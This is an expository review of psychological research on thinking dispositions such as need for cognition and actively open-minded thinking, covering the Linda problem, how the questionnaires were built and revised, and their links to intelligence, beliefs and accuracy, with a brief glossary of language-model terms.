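# Thinking Dispositions and Rational Performance Beyond Intelligence, in People and in Language Models

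## Ability, disposition and rational performance

A thinking disposition is a lasting tendency to form beliefs and make decisions in a certain way, such as looking for evidence against a view before settling on it. Psychologists distinguish these tendencies from cognitive ability, which is what a person can do on mental tasks when trying their best and what intelligence tests measure. Someone may be able to find the flaw in an argument but seldom look for one. Since the 1980s, Jonathan Baron, Keith Stanovich and other psychologists have studied how much dispositions help explain who reasons well, beyond what ability explains. More recently, researchers have begun to ask a similar question about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

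In this literature, reasoning well means showing rational performance, which can be epistemic or instrumental. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, define epistemic rationality as holding beliefs that fit the available evidence, and instrumental rationality as acting appropriately given one's goals and beliefs. An investor makes an epistemic error by expecting a costly managed fund to beat a cheap index fund despite their track records. If the investor knows the track records and wants only the return, but buys the costly fund because its name is familiar, the error is instrumental. Psychologists measure both kinds of rationality mostly with heuristics-and-biases tasks, in which an appealing quick answer conflicts with the one that logic, probability or decision theory supports. Examples include a well-known puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball, and the Linda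 problem, discussed below.

### What people can do and what they tend to do

Psychologists distinguish between maximal and typical performance. Maximal performance is what a person does when they know exactly what the task is and try as hard as possible. Typical performance is what they do when left to decide how to approach the task, including whether it deserves any effort. For example, an editor who is told that a page contains ten misprints, and who has a bet that depends on finding them all, may find all ten. On an ordinary day, the same editor may find six. Intelligence tests measure maximal performance. Thinking dispositions belong with typical performance, and *Intelligence in the Wild*, a review of the idea, places them in everyday circumstances, where people have no carefully framed test to specify the intellectual task.

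The word "disposition" comes from philosophy. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle held that to call a pane of glass brittle is to say that it would break if something struck it hard enough. A pane can therefore be brittle without ever breaking. U. T. Place, in a lexicon entry called *Dispositions*, points out that Ryle's term covers both capacities and tendencies. We measure a capacity by its upper limit and a tendency by the middle of the range of what a person actually does. So one good performance, luck aside, is enough to establish a capacity, but it takes many occasions to establish a tendency.

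Philosophers have since found counterexamples to the plain conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a glass in protective packing that would not break if struck, though it still seems fragile. (Some philosophers reply that the packed glass has lost its disposition to break when struck, and keeps only a disposition to break when struck without packing.) The entry also describes a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but would break if struck, because someone nearby who hates styrofoam would hear the blow and tear it apart. People's behavior can mislead about their dispositions in the same ways. A careful reasoner can look careless with only ten seconds for a hard problem, and a careless one can look careful with a teacher at their shoulder saying "check that."

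A thinking disposition is usefully defined as what someone would tend to do in a given kind of situation without being told to. Examples in Stanovich and Toplak's *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (2023) are gathering information before making up one's mind, matching the strength of an opinion to the strength of the evidence, and thinking about consequences before acting.

Perkins, Jay and Tishman (1993), in *Beyond Abilities*, define a thinking disposition more broadly, as a combination of inclination, sensitivity to occasion, and ability. Sensitivity to occasion is a real addition, because a person may be quite willing to look for contrary evidence but never notice when it is needed. Including ability is more awkward, because Stanovich and others want to separate dispositions from ability.

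### The Linda problem

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave people a short description of a woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright; she studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear protests. In the simplest version, 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia had to choose the more probable of two statements: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second statement.

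It cannot be the more probable one. Take a thousand women who fit the sketch and suppose that 20 of them are bank tellers. The feminist bank tellers are some or all of those 20, so there cannot be 21 of them. In general

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

for any A and B, whether or not they have anything to do with each other. Tversky and Kahneman call the error the conjunction fallacy and explain it by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and does not sound like a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the portrait while it can only lower the probability. When people ranked a longer list of statements about her, the average ranking by probability correlated .98 with a ranking by resemblance.

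Suppose that Ana and Ben both choose the longer statement. Ana has never learned that a conjunction cannot be more probable than its parts, so being more willing to reflect would help her little. Only Ben's failure can be dispositional, since he has learned this rule and could write it down in an exam, but chooses the longer statement because it sounds like Linda.

Stanovich and West give a purer example of Ana's problem. A virus infects 1 person in 1,000. A test for it detects every infection but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. How likely is it that a randomly chosen person with a positive result has the virus? The most common answer is 95%. But among 1,000 people, the test will give one true positive and about 50 false ones (5% of 999), so the correct answer is 1 in 51, or roughly 2%. Someone who doesn't know that the rarity of the disease matters may think about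 the problem for a long time without solving it.

Ben's failure can be dispositional, but it need not be. In interviews, Tversky and Kahneman found that students without statistical training generally noticed that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers and accepted the rule in the abstract, yet did not treat it as settling the matter. One student who had conceded the rule explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." This looks like half-knowledge of the rule. When 58 students read the correct argument and the argument from resemblance side by side, 65% found the resemblance argument more convincing. A reluctance to search for the right argument cannot explain this, since the students had it in front of them.

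People who know a rule of probability may still fail to apply it. One group in the Linda study consisted of Stanford doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics. When asked to rank eight statements about Linda, including the two critical ones, 85% of them committed the conjunction fallacy, compared with 89% of undergraduates with no statistics training. The doctoral students very probably knew the rule. In a more transparent version, where people rated the two critical statements on a nine-point scale, the error rate was 82% among untrained undergraduates and 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. These graduate students were not the doctoral group, so the comparison is rough, but knowledge seems to have helped very little when its relevance was hidden and a good deal when it was visible.

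Physicians behaved much like the doctoral students. When internists ranked a patient's possible symptoms by probability, they ranked an unlikely symptom as less probable than the same symptom together with a likely one 91% of the time on average. Another 24 physicians, mostly hospital residents, discussed their errors as a group. They did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

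An old objection holds that people make no error here, because they read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out this reading by describing Linda as a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement, and 57% still rated the conjunction higher. They also asked 62 physicians directly, and 60 said they had not taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one. So the objection explains some of the answers but leaves a large share unexplained.

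The size of that remainder depends on conditions. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2010) found significantly fewer violations under mild incentives than Tversky and Kahneman had reported, and far fewer still when people could consult one another, particularly in groups of three. The paper concludes that the fallacy may matter little for real economic decisions. The incentive result is more informative for separating Ana from Ben. People don't learn probability from a small payment, so anyone who answers correctly because of it already had the knowledge and wasn't using it. People who consult others may instead learn the rule from them.

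### What intelligence tests leave out

Ben will probably do well on an intelligence test. Stanovich and Toplak give two reasons why such a test may not expose his weakness: the instructions for each item make the task clear, and the items contain no tempting wrong answer. The Linda problem has a very tempting wrong answer, and its wording doesn't indicate how to weigh Linda's resemblance to a feminist against the fact that one group contains the other. (The correct weight for resemblance is zero.) Asking Ben explicitly whether a conjunction can be more probable than its parts would show that he knows the rule, but not whether he uses it unprompted.

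Critics see the vagueness of heuristics-and-biases tasks as a defect, but Stanovich and Toplak think it is what makes the tasks diagnostic, because they want to know which reading of the problem a person defaults to. This defence works best for people who, like the dismayed physicians, agree that the probability reading was right once they see it. It is harder to apply to the student who thought the question was about opinions.

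Stanovich and West put the correlations between intelligence and a range of probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks at roughly .20 to .35. Intelligence therefore accounts for only about 4 to 12% of the differences between people on these tasks, so able people can still reason badly. Dispositions need not explain all the remaining differences. Gaps in knowledge like Ana's explain some of them and measurement error explains more, and finding out what is left requires separate statistical tests.

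Intelligence tests measure more than capacity. *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* (Baron, 2018) gives the example of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used set of pattern puzzles that people usually solve under little or no time pressure. In many problem-solving tasks, people who take longer also get more right. Patience may therefore raise a test-taker's score, and an intelligence score may already reflect some of the thinking dispositions that researchers hope to measure in addition to intelligence.

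### Baron's and Stanovich's frameworks

Baron accepts this mixture. In *Rationality and Intelligence* (1985), he argued that rational thinking is part of intelligence. He defined intelligence as the set of general traits that help people achieve their rational goals, whatever those goals are, rather than as what intelligence tests measure. A trait is general if its definition does not tie it to one subject or type of task. Experiments must then determine whether people who show the trait in one task also show it in another. Mental speed and memory qualify under this definition, as do perseverance and open-mindedness. Baron saw no reason to exclude the latter two merely because they are inclinations and people can acquire them.

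Stanovich uses "intelligence" to mean roughly what intelligence tests measure, such as working memory, perceptual speed and efficient retrieval from long-term memory. He treats rationality as a broader construct, to which both cognitive ability and thinking dispositions contribute. Stanovich and West also treat knowledge as a separate factor, because rational performance requires some knowledge, such as probability and scientific method, and suffers from other things people have learned, such as astrology.

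Much of this disagreement is about words. Both men think that capacities and dispositions jointly produce good thinking, and both would expect some clever people to reason badly. Baron would call such people deficient in one component of intelligence, while Stanovich would call them intelligent but less than rational. The choice of definition matters when researchers hold intelligence scores constant and check whether a disposition still predicts anything. This is the natural test on Stanovich's view, but on Baron's it may be too severe, because it can remove some of the disposition along with the ability. Baron notes that all the measures of ability and reflective style he knows of correlate with one another, which makes their effects hard to separate. Stanovich's usage has become convenient for empirical work because it lets researchers use "intelligence" to mean a score, but Baron's warning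 that the score may partly reflect disposition still applies.

### Why more is not always better

More ability is better or at least does no harm, but most thinking dispositions can be excessive. Stanovich and Toplak describe the relation between these dispositions and rationality as an inverted U, in which performance rises with the disposition up to a point and then falls. For example, someone who reflected without limit would never decide anything, and someone who revised every belief at the slightest prompting would hardly have a stable personality.

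Baron's account of thinking shows where the turn comes. He treats thinking as a search for possible answers, evidence and goals, together with inferences from what turns up. Further search is worthwhile only while its expected benefit exceeds its cost. In a simplified form, a person should go on while

$$p \times G > c,$$

where *p* is the chance that more search will lead to a better choice, *G* is how much better that choice would be, and *c* is the cost of the search. Suppose another hour of comparing laptops has a 10% chance of turning up one worth $60 more to the buyer. The hour is worth $6, and most people should stop. If the choice is between two cancer treatments, *G* is enormous and the same 10% justifies a great deal of reading. If nothing the person could find would change the decision, *p* is zero and all further search is waste.

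Baron also separates the amount of thinking from its direction. Someone can spend an hour collecting reasons for the option they already prefer and improve nothing. So a person can think too much and still be unfair to the alternatives.

Researchers usually report that people who score higher on reflectiveness or open-mindedness perform better. Stanovich and Toplak explain this by arguing that most people have too little of both traits, which puts them on the rising side of the curve. A positive correlation in such a sample is good evidence that more reflection would help the average person, but not that it would help someone near the top of the scale. For the same reason, Stanovich and Toplak use disposition questionnaires as supplements in their own battery of rationality tests and do not count a high score on them as rationality in itself.

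### Basic terms for language models

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because this choice is usually partly random, the same question can get different answers on different runs, so a single answer is weak evidence of what a model tends to do.

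Developers make such a model in two main stages. In pre-training, they adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a conspiracy theorist's blog post about as readily as a legal contract. In post-training, they adjust the weights further using examples of good answers, ratings of the model's own answers, and rewards for results such as correctly solving a mathematics problem. This turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

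The prompt is the text someone gives the model to respond to. The context is all the input the model has when it produces the next token: the prompt, any standing instructions from the company that runs the service, the earlier conversation, documents, and the part of the answer already produced. In ordinary use, the context changes between conversations but the weights don't. So if a model handles evidence carefully in one conversation and carelessly in another, the difference comes from the context or chance. A reliable difference between two models in the same context comes from how their developers built and trained them.

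## Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking

The Need for Cognition Scale is probably the most widely used questionnaire on thinking dispositions. Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, a meaning the social psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty gave the term in 1982. They used "need" to mean only a tendency, not a state of deprivation like hunger.

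Like other thinking dispositions, need for cognition concerns typical performance. An encyclopedia entry, *Need for Cognition*, notes that low scorers can think as much and as well as high scorers when the situation strongly calls for it. For example, a low scorer may read a mortgage contract as carefully as a high scorer. The trait should matter more when nothing indicates that careful reading is worth the effort.

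### Building and shortening the scale

Cacioppo and Petty (1982), in *The Need for Cognition*, began by giving a pool of statements to university faculty and assembly-line workers, two groups they expected to differ. According to Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf (2018), in *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*, the pool held 45 statements, and Cacioppo and Petty kept the 34 that separated the groups. This filter is crude because professors and factory workers also differ in schooling and vocabulary, so a statement could separate them without having much to do with enjoying thought.

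The later studies partly answer that worry. Among 400 undergraduates, a much more uniform group, the answers still formed one main factor, so people who endorsed one statement tended to endorse the others. In a further study of 104 people, scores rose with general intelligence, fell weakly with closed-mindedness, and were unrelated to the wish to make a good impression. Finally, Cacioppo and Petty gave people a simple or a complex version of a tedious number-circling task. On average people liked the two versions about equally, but those higher in need for cognition tended to prefer the complex one.

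In 1984 Cacioppo, Petty and Chuan Feng Kao cut the scale to 18 items, and most researchers now use this form. It correlates at .95 with the long one, partly because the two share items. People rate how characteristic each statement is of them, from 1 to 5. UBC Sauder's *Need for Cognition* gives "I prefer complex to simple problems" as a sample item, along with "Thinking is not my idea of fun", which counts against need for cognition. Wabash College reproduces others, including one about wanting a life full of puzzles and another about feeling relief, rather than satisfaction, after a task that took a lot of mental effort.

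Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues later produced a six-item version, using data from 1,596 people in the United States and Britain. In an earlier replication project, researchers had used six unvalidated items and failed to reproduce the classic result that need for cognition changes how much the strength of an argument affects persuasion. Others then obtained the result with the full 18-item scale. *Short-Scale Construction Using Meta-Analytic Ant Colony Optimization* pooled 87 samples with 90,215 people and found that the full scale's negatively worded items distort scores. The best explanation was acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever they say.

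### Neighboring traits

Openness to experience, one of the Big Five personality traits, includes an interest in art, feelings and novelty as well as ideas. Need for cognition resembles only the interest in ideas. Someone can love unfamiliar music and food and still avoid puzzles. Need for cognition also differs from curiosity, which is a desire for knowledge. Looking up an answer may satisfy a curious person, while a person high in need for cognition would often rather work it out.

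Typical intellectual engagement is harder to separate from need for cognition. The psychologists Maynard Goff and Phillip Ackerman introduced it in 1992 as a personality trait to go with typical, rather than maximal, intellectual performance. It covers attraction to intellectually taxing activities, including reading. *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* (Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of .78 to .87 between the two scales. Need for cognition scales usually have reliabilities of .80 to .90, and two questionnaires that reliable could hardly correlate more strongly even if they measured exactly the same thing. The paper also cites a study in which a single factor explained 67% of the variance across several scales of curiosity and related traits, so these traits are less distinct in people's answers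 than in their definitions.

Actively open-minded thinking (AOT), the tendency to look for contrary evidence and revise one's views accordingly, differs from all of these because it concerns the direction of thought. Carla, for example, has held the same view on nuclear power since she was nineteen. She reads about it most evenings, enjoys technical reports, and can happily spend a weekend finding the weak point in an opponent's argument, but she has never spent an hour looking for one in her own. An accurate measure of AOT would put her near the bottom. If she answered honestly, she would still score near the top of the Need for Cognition Scale, because none of its 18 items concerns what a person does with evidence against their own view.

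More thought may even make Carla's view more extreme. Psychologists have found that people's attitudes can polarize when they merely think about an issue, without any new information. Some studies found that this happens more in people low in need for cognition, while others found that it happens more in people high in it. *Need for cognition and thought-induced attitude polarization* offers evidence that the first pattern may come from participants' guesses about what the experimenter wanted, and finds no such explanation for the second. The evidence therefore leans toward more polarization in people high in need for cognition, like Carla, but a single study does not settle the question.

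### Four thinking styles

Christie Newton, Justin Feeney and Gordon Pennycook separated these tendencies empirically in 2023. They collected 265 items from 15 existing scales and gave random subsets to 774 people, together with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. They kept items that correlated at least .21 with CRT performance. Five more studies with 1,196 people reduced these to 24 items measuring four styles:

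- AOT, here mostly the rejection of statements such as "Whether something feels true is more important than evidence."
- Close-minded thinking, which means seeing truth in black and white.
- Preference for intuitive thinking, or trust in hunches.
- Preference for effortful thinking, with items drawn from need for cognition scales.

The styles overlap only moderately. In a sample of about 400 Americans recruited online, AOT and preference for effortful thinking correlated at .33. If scores follow a bell curve, about 39% of the people above the median in preference for effortful thinking are below the median in AOT, though few of them will be as one-sided as Carla.

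The same participants answered questions about their beliefs and feelings. The table gives standardized regression coefficients. Each is the predicted change in an outcome, in standard deviations, when one style rises by one standard deviation and the other three stay fixed. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Outcome | AOT | Close-minded | Intuitive | Effortful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
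| Religious belief | −.47* | .17* | .02 | −.05 |
| Paranormal belief | −.25* | −.11* | .26* | −.03 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | −.37* | .06 | .17* | −.08 |
| Finding random buzzword sentences profound | −.26* | .02 | .15* | .00 |
| Judging harmless but disgusting acts to be wrong | −.14* | .21* | .14* | .07 |
| Disgust at those acts | .01 | .10* | .17* | .10 |
| Self-rated empathy | −.07 | .04 | .18* | .38* |
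| Self-rated happiness | −.19* | .14* | .09 | .38* |

Preference for effortful thinking predicted happiness and empathy better than any other style did, but it did not predict doubtful beliefs once the other styles were in the model. *Think your way to happiness*, a meta-analysis of 52 samples, also found a positive correlation (.20) between need for cognition and well-being. AOT's very large coefficient for religious belief needs more caution, because several of its items mention "beliefs", which religious people may take to mean their faith.

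The second study used nationally representative samples of 1,090 Americans and 1,001 Canadians in August 2020. It tests accuracy better because it included false claims about COVID-19 and a set of true and false headlines about vaccination. Belief in the false claims correlated with AOT at −.58 in the United States and −.52 in Canada, and with preference for effortful thinking at −.41 in both. In the American sample, telling true headlines from false ones correlated with AOT at .45 and with preference for effortful thinking at .39. When Newton and colleagues put all four styles and the CRT into one regression, preference for effortful thinking still predicted telling the headlines apart. Its coefficients were .15 in the United States and .14 in Canada, compared with .25 for AOT in both countries. Preference for effortful thinking had no independent relation to attitudes toward vaccination.

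Newton and colleagues conclude that a preference for effortful thinking is not characteristic of critical thinking and skepticism. That conclusion is too strong given the main results. However, their subscale may make the enjoyment of thinking look more important than it is. They discarded items unrelated to performance on the CRT, and three of the six remaining items are closer to self-rated ability than to enjoyment. One reads "I'm not that good at figuring out complicated problems," and the other two concern being analytical or reasoning well.

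### Cognitive ability and academic achievement

People who enjoy effortful thinking tend to score somewhat higher on intelligence tests. Schweitzer and colleagues combined studies of need for cognition and typical intellectual engagement and found an average correlation of .23 with general intelligence (8,479 participants). If both scores follow a bell curve, a person above the median on one has about a 57% chance of being above the median on the other. The correlation was .18 with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems (25,367 participants), and .26 with crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge (14,651 participants). Correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects changed these correlations by only about .02.

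The two traits are nearly identical as questionnaires, but here they were related to intelligence in slightly different ways. Need for cognition was more strongly related to fluid intelligence than typical intellectual engagement was (.19 against .12), but less strongly related to crystallized intelligence (.24 against .35), perhaps because the engagement questionnaire includes items about reading.

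Need for cognition had almost no relation to inhibition, the ability to suppress a dominant response or ignore a distraction, with a correlation of .04 that was not statistically significant. This is somewhat surprising, since good reasoning often requires holding back a quick answer. But laboratory tests of inhibition are narrow and rather dull, and people who love philosophical problems may not try hard on them.

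Need for cognition has a modest positive correlation with academic achievement. A meta-analysis by Liu and Nesbit, cited in *Need for Cognition Predicts Academic Interest Development but Not the Other Way*, found an average correlation of .20, which rose with grade level. Earlier meta-analyses, summarized in *Academic Self-Concept Wins the Race*, found correlations of .17 with achievement and .26 with college entrance tests. The same paper describes a study of secondary schools in which the correlation was .18 in the most demanding track and .11 in the middle one. Need for cognition may therefore help more when schoolwork gives students more opportunity to think. Some studies find that it predicts grades beyond cognitive ability. Academic success also seems to increase need for cognition. *On the Interplay of Motivational Characteristics and Academic Achievement* (2024) followed students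 over time and found that each influenced the other.

### Framing, belief bias and other errors

The evidence on heuristics-and-biases tasks is much less consistent. *Yes, I Can*, an article on need for cognition and confidence, describes high scorers as less susceptible to cognitive biases. Only some studies find this for framing effects, in which people's choices change with the wording or format of the same facts. Kakinohana and Pilati (2023), in *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, cite findings on both sides and add a null result from 409 Brazilian adults.

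The framing task asked which of two cars to replace. Suppose one swap goes from 5 to 10 kilometers per liter and another from 10 to 20. The second looks like the bigger improvement, but over 100 kilometers it saves 5 liters, while the first saves 10. Participants saw fuel consumption both as distance per liter and as liters per distance, and each time rated their preference from 1 to 7, with 7 for the worse swap. The average was 4.93 with distance per liter and 2.67 with liters per distance, so the bias was strong. It was almost uncorrelated with need for cognition (r = .04).

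This null result is weaker evidence than it looks. Kakinohana and Pilati scored each person by the difference between their two answers, so someone who firmly chose the worse swap both times would show no framing effect. People who did better on objective tests of number skills showed slightly larger framing effects (a correlation of .19), possibly because they made better use of the clear format but fell for the misleading one like everyone else. A score based on only two answers is also noisy, which pushes any correlation toward zero.

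Need for cognition was also unrelated to two other biases in the same sample. It correlated .03 with the certainty effect, an extra attraction to sure gains, and −.03 with outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. In a regression, high scorers showed more anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate. However, the measure counted a small change between two estimates as anchoring, and Kakinohana and Pilati suggest that high scorers may have noticed the manipulation and refused to change their estimates.

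Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is an invalid argument with a true conclusion. Kakinohana and Pilati cite a study by Thomson and Oppenheimer in which people higher in need for cognition resisted this bias better. The trait may help with such problems because they look like puzzles. In a framing problem, each version looks complete, so even a person who enjoys hard thinking may see nothing to think about.

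### More thinking and more knowledge

The simplest explanation of the trait's benefits is that people who enjoy thinking do more of it. According to *Yes, I Can*, high scorers search for information more intensively, while low scorers more often rely on shortcuts such as the status of a source. Over many years, high scorers should also learn more, including the rules of probability that some reasoning tasks require.

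Schweitzer and colleagues think accumulated knowledge explains why the correlation is larger with crystallized than with fluid intelligence. Extra effort during a vocabulary test does little for someone who never learned the words, so a high score reflects earlier learning. Another possible reason is that many tests of fluid intelligence have time limits, which may reduce or remove the advantage of thinking patiently. They could not check this because too few studies reported time limits.

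Long-term studies give the knowledge explanation little direct support. In the studies Schweitzer and colleagues review, need for cognition or typical intellectual engagement predicted later growth in crystallized intelligence only weakly or uncertainly. In one study, need for cognition predicted gains in fluid intelligence over a year, but in another, which followed adolescents for two years, typical intellectual engagement did not. Some evidence also suggests that ability comes first. In one study, children with higher fluid intelligence later gained more in need for cognition, perhaps because people come to like what they do well. Most of these studies cover only a year or two of school, which may be too short for small differences in reading and study to build up.

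Laboratory evidence also gives little support to the idea that curious people generally learn more from the same material. *Better open than intellectual* reports four studies with 649 people in all, in which openness to experience predicted how much knowledge people attained, largely independently of cognitive ability. Intellectual curiosity, a close relative of need for cognition, did not. A laboratory session cannot reproduce decades of voluntary reading, but some sign of a general learning advantage should have appeared.

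Even when enjoyment leads people to think more, the extra thinking can introduce errors. In a standard memory experiment, people study a list of related words, such as "table" and "legs", and later have to pick out the words they saw. People high in need for cognition are more likely to "remember" the word "chair", which wasn't on the list, probably because they thought of chairs while studying the list.

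## Actively open-minded thinking and how it is measured

Baron introduced the concept of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) in the 1980s. It is meant to capture what is missing when, for example, someone reads about nuclear power most evenings but never looks for anything that might change their mind. The concept builds on his account of thinking as a search for possibilities, evidence and goals. For a couple buying a house, the possibilities are the houses on the market, the evidence is what they learn about each one, and the goals are what they want from a home, such as a short commute. AOT requires enough searching, as well as fairness and appropriate confidence.

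Search is fair when people look for the evidence that best distinguishes the possibilities. Suppose the couple has almost settled on a house with a lovely garden and a damp patch in the cellar, and they have one free afternoon. A second look at the garden will only make them feel better about their choice, while a surveyor's opinion of the damp could change it. Fair search therefore doesn't require equal time for every side. Inference must also be fair, so damp should count as heavily against this house as it would against another.

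Confidence should depend on how thorough the search was and how strongly the results favor one answer. People may rationally skip the search when it would take too much time, effort or money, but they should then hold their opinion tentatively and not impose it on others. They also don't have to do all the searching themselves. The couple can be confident in a surveyor's report because the surveyor has looked under the floor.

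### A habit, a norm and a standard

AOT can be a habit, a norm that someone endorses, or a standard for judging other people's thinking. Carla has the norm and the standard but not the habit. If asked, she sincerely agrees that people should consider evidence against their views. When an anti-nuclear columnist ignores an obvious objection, she notices and trusts the columnist less. But she doesn't look for objections to her own view.

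Baron thinks the standard is especially important in politics, because nobody has time to investigate trade, immigration and crime personally. Citizens have to decide whom to trust, which they can do by asking how a source reached its conclusions. For example, someone who knows that astronomers look for mistakes in one another's work, and that astrologers have no standard procedure for doing so, can trust astronomy without checking any of it. AOT therefore differs from general skepticism, which may lead people to doubt even reliable sources.

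### From 41 items to 13

Stanovich and West published the first widely used AOT questionnaire in 1997. They wrote items on reflectiveness, contrary evidence and willingness to stay undecided, and took others from existing scales of dogmatism, openness to experience and categorical thinking (the habit of sorting people and ideas into rigid classes). In 1999 Walter Sá, West and Stanovich added nine items on whether people treat their beliefs as part of who they are. By 2007 the scale had 41 items.

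Stanovich and Toplak describe that version as a conceptual amalgam, and an outside analysis supports them. Annika Svedholm-Häkkinen and Marjaana Lindeman found four separate factors in the answers, including one they labeled "Liberalism". Only the factor about revising beliefs in response to evidence was closely related to superstition or trust in alternative medicine.

Stanovich, West and Toplak had by then cut the scale to 30 items for the battery of rationality tests they published in 2016. They removed items on dogmatism and categorical thinking because these traits are related to AOT but do not define it, and items about enjoying ideas and puzzles because these were closer to need for cognition. They also removed items about openness to other values because some of them favored secular or left-wing respondents. For example, respondents lost points for agreeing that we should look to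 religious authorities for moral decisions, but someone who deferred just as readily to a university bioethicist would not lose points.

The 2023 version has 13 items, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly). One item is "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their opinions." Agreeing with other items, such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" and "Coming to decisions quickly is a sign of wisdom," lowers the score. Stanovich and Toplak estimate the reliability at .84 from earlier answers to 12 of the items, which is good for such a short questionnaire.

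### The word "belief"

The 13 items use the word "opinions" where earlier versions used "beliefs". The wording changed after researchers found very strong negative correlations between AOT and religiosity. Jared Piazza and Justin Landy had found a correlation of −.58 with self-reported religiosity and −.70 with the view that morality rests on divine authority. Two other teams had found correlations of −.61 and −.67 with similar measures. In Stanovich and Toplak's own studies, the correlation was usually between −.25 and −.40.

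The other teams had used short forms of seven or eight items, at least half of which were about revising beliefs. Such items made up 24% of the 41-item version and 30% of the 30-item version. A typical one was "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence." It doesn't name a belief, so respondents have to supply their own. A secular person may think of a preference for Pepsi over Coke, while a religious person may think of God. The religious person then faces a much harder question and gets a lower score, even if both are equally willing to change their minds about soft drinks. Secular respondents might also hesitate if the item asked about their vote against Donald Trump.

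Stanovich and Toplak admit that they overlooked this problem for years, perhaps because everyone who wrote the items was secular. They add that they would have noticed it sooner if the correlation had been in the opposite direction. The size of the inflation matters because a correlation of −.70 between two imprecise scales could come close to −1 after correction for measurement error, which would make religiosity look identical to closed-mindedness.

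In *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020) tested the wording by randomly assigning 539 Americans to answer either an eight-item scale about "beliefs" or a revised scale about "opinions". The table shows how each version correlated with other measures.

| Measure | "Beliefs" | "Opinions" |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | −.42 | −.20 |
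| Traditional moral values | −.37 | −.17 |
| Conservative political opinions | −.55 | −.36 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | −.20 | −.25 |
| Paranormal belief | −.14 | −.22 |
| Agreement with mainstream science | .40 | .39 |
| Valuing kindness and fairness | .12 | .48 |

The correlation with religious belief fell by half. About 450 people answered the religion questions, and with that many, chance would produce such a large gap only about once in a hundred experiments. The correlations with conspiracy theories, the paranormal and science weakened only slightly or grew, so the revised scale lost little of its power to predict doubtful beliefs. The large rise in the correlation with kindness and fairness is odd, and the wording problem doesn't explain it.

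The experiment does not isolate the effect of a single word, because Pennycook and colleagues also changed two other items. "Opinion" may also distort answers in the opposite direction, because people can take it to mean a matter of taste, which is easy to revise. The share of people scoring at or below the middle of the scale fell from 43% with "beliefs" to 20% with "opinions", and some of that drop may have come from making the question easier rather than fairer.

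Better wording has not removed the scale's correlation with religion and politics. In *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, Stanovich and Toplak gave the 13-item scale to about 680 people and found correlations of −.33 with religiosity and .36 with liberalism. To check whether the scale was just measuring liberalism, they included attitudes and claims that appeal to liberals but that an open-minded person should doubt. One claim was that Trump's campaign had staged the July 2024 attempt to assassinate him. Liberals were more likely to believe it (.34), while people with high AOT scores were less likely to (−.15). Left-wing authoritarianism similarly correlated .32 with liberalism and −.20 with AOT. These results show that the scale does not measure only liberalism.

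Political allegiance still affects how well the scale predicts beliefs. In another study by Pennycook and colleagues, with 778 Americans and the "opinion" wording, AOT correlated .46 with agreement with mainstream science among Democrats but only .19 among Republicans. Its correlation with belief in conspiracy theories was −.32 among Democrats and −.12 among Republicans, and the latter was not statistically significant. Results from a mostly liberal sample may therefore exaggerate how strongly AOT predicts such beliefs in the general population.

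### Gathering information

Most of these studies compare one set of questionnaire answers with another, but *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) measured what people did. In its first study, 183 Americans saw a jumble of objects on a screen for four seconds, such as 47 balls in four colors. They could look again as many times as they liked before saying which kind of object was most common and giving a range that they were 80% sure contained the total number. People were overconfident about the totals, since their ranges contained the right number only 52% of the time.

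People with higher AOT scores looked more often and gave better answers. AOT scores explained about 6% of the differences in how often people looked (a correlation of roughly .25), 3% in how often they picked the most common object (.18), and 8% in how often their ranges were right (.28). Need for cognition predicted neither looking nor accuracy, although one might expect people who enjoy thinking to look longer.

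The second study tested whether the extra looking explained the better answers. Haran and colleagues showed 220 new participants the objects two, five or eight times, without letting them choose how many. AOT no longer predicted accuracy, which is consistent with the idea that high scorers had done better because they gathered more information. The task does not test the fairness that is central to Baron's concept, because participants do not start with a favored answer to defend.

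In the third study, 200 people predicted the winners of ten football games from a past season. Before each prediction they could request up to ten facts about the teams, and they requested about two on average. High scorers again asked for more. In the six games that the team with the better record won, high scorers also predicted more accurately (a correlation of about .21) and were less overconfident, because they were right more often and not because they felt less sure.

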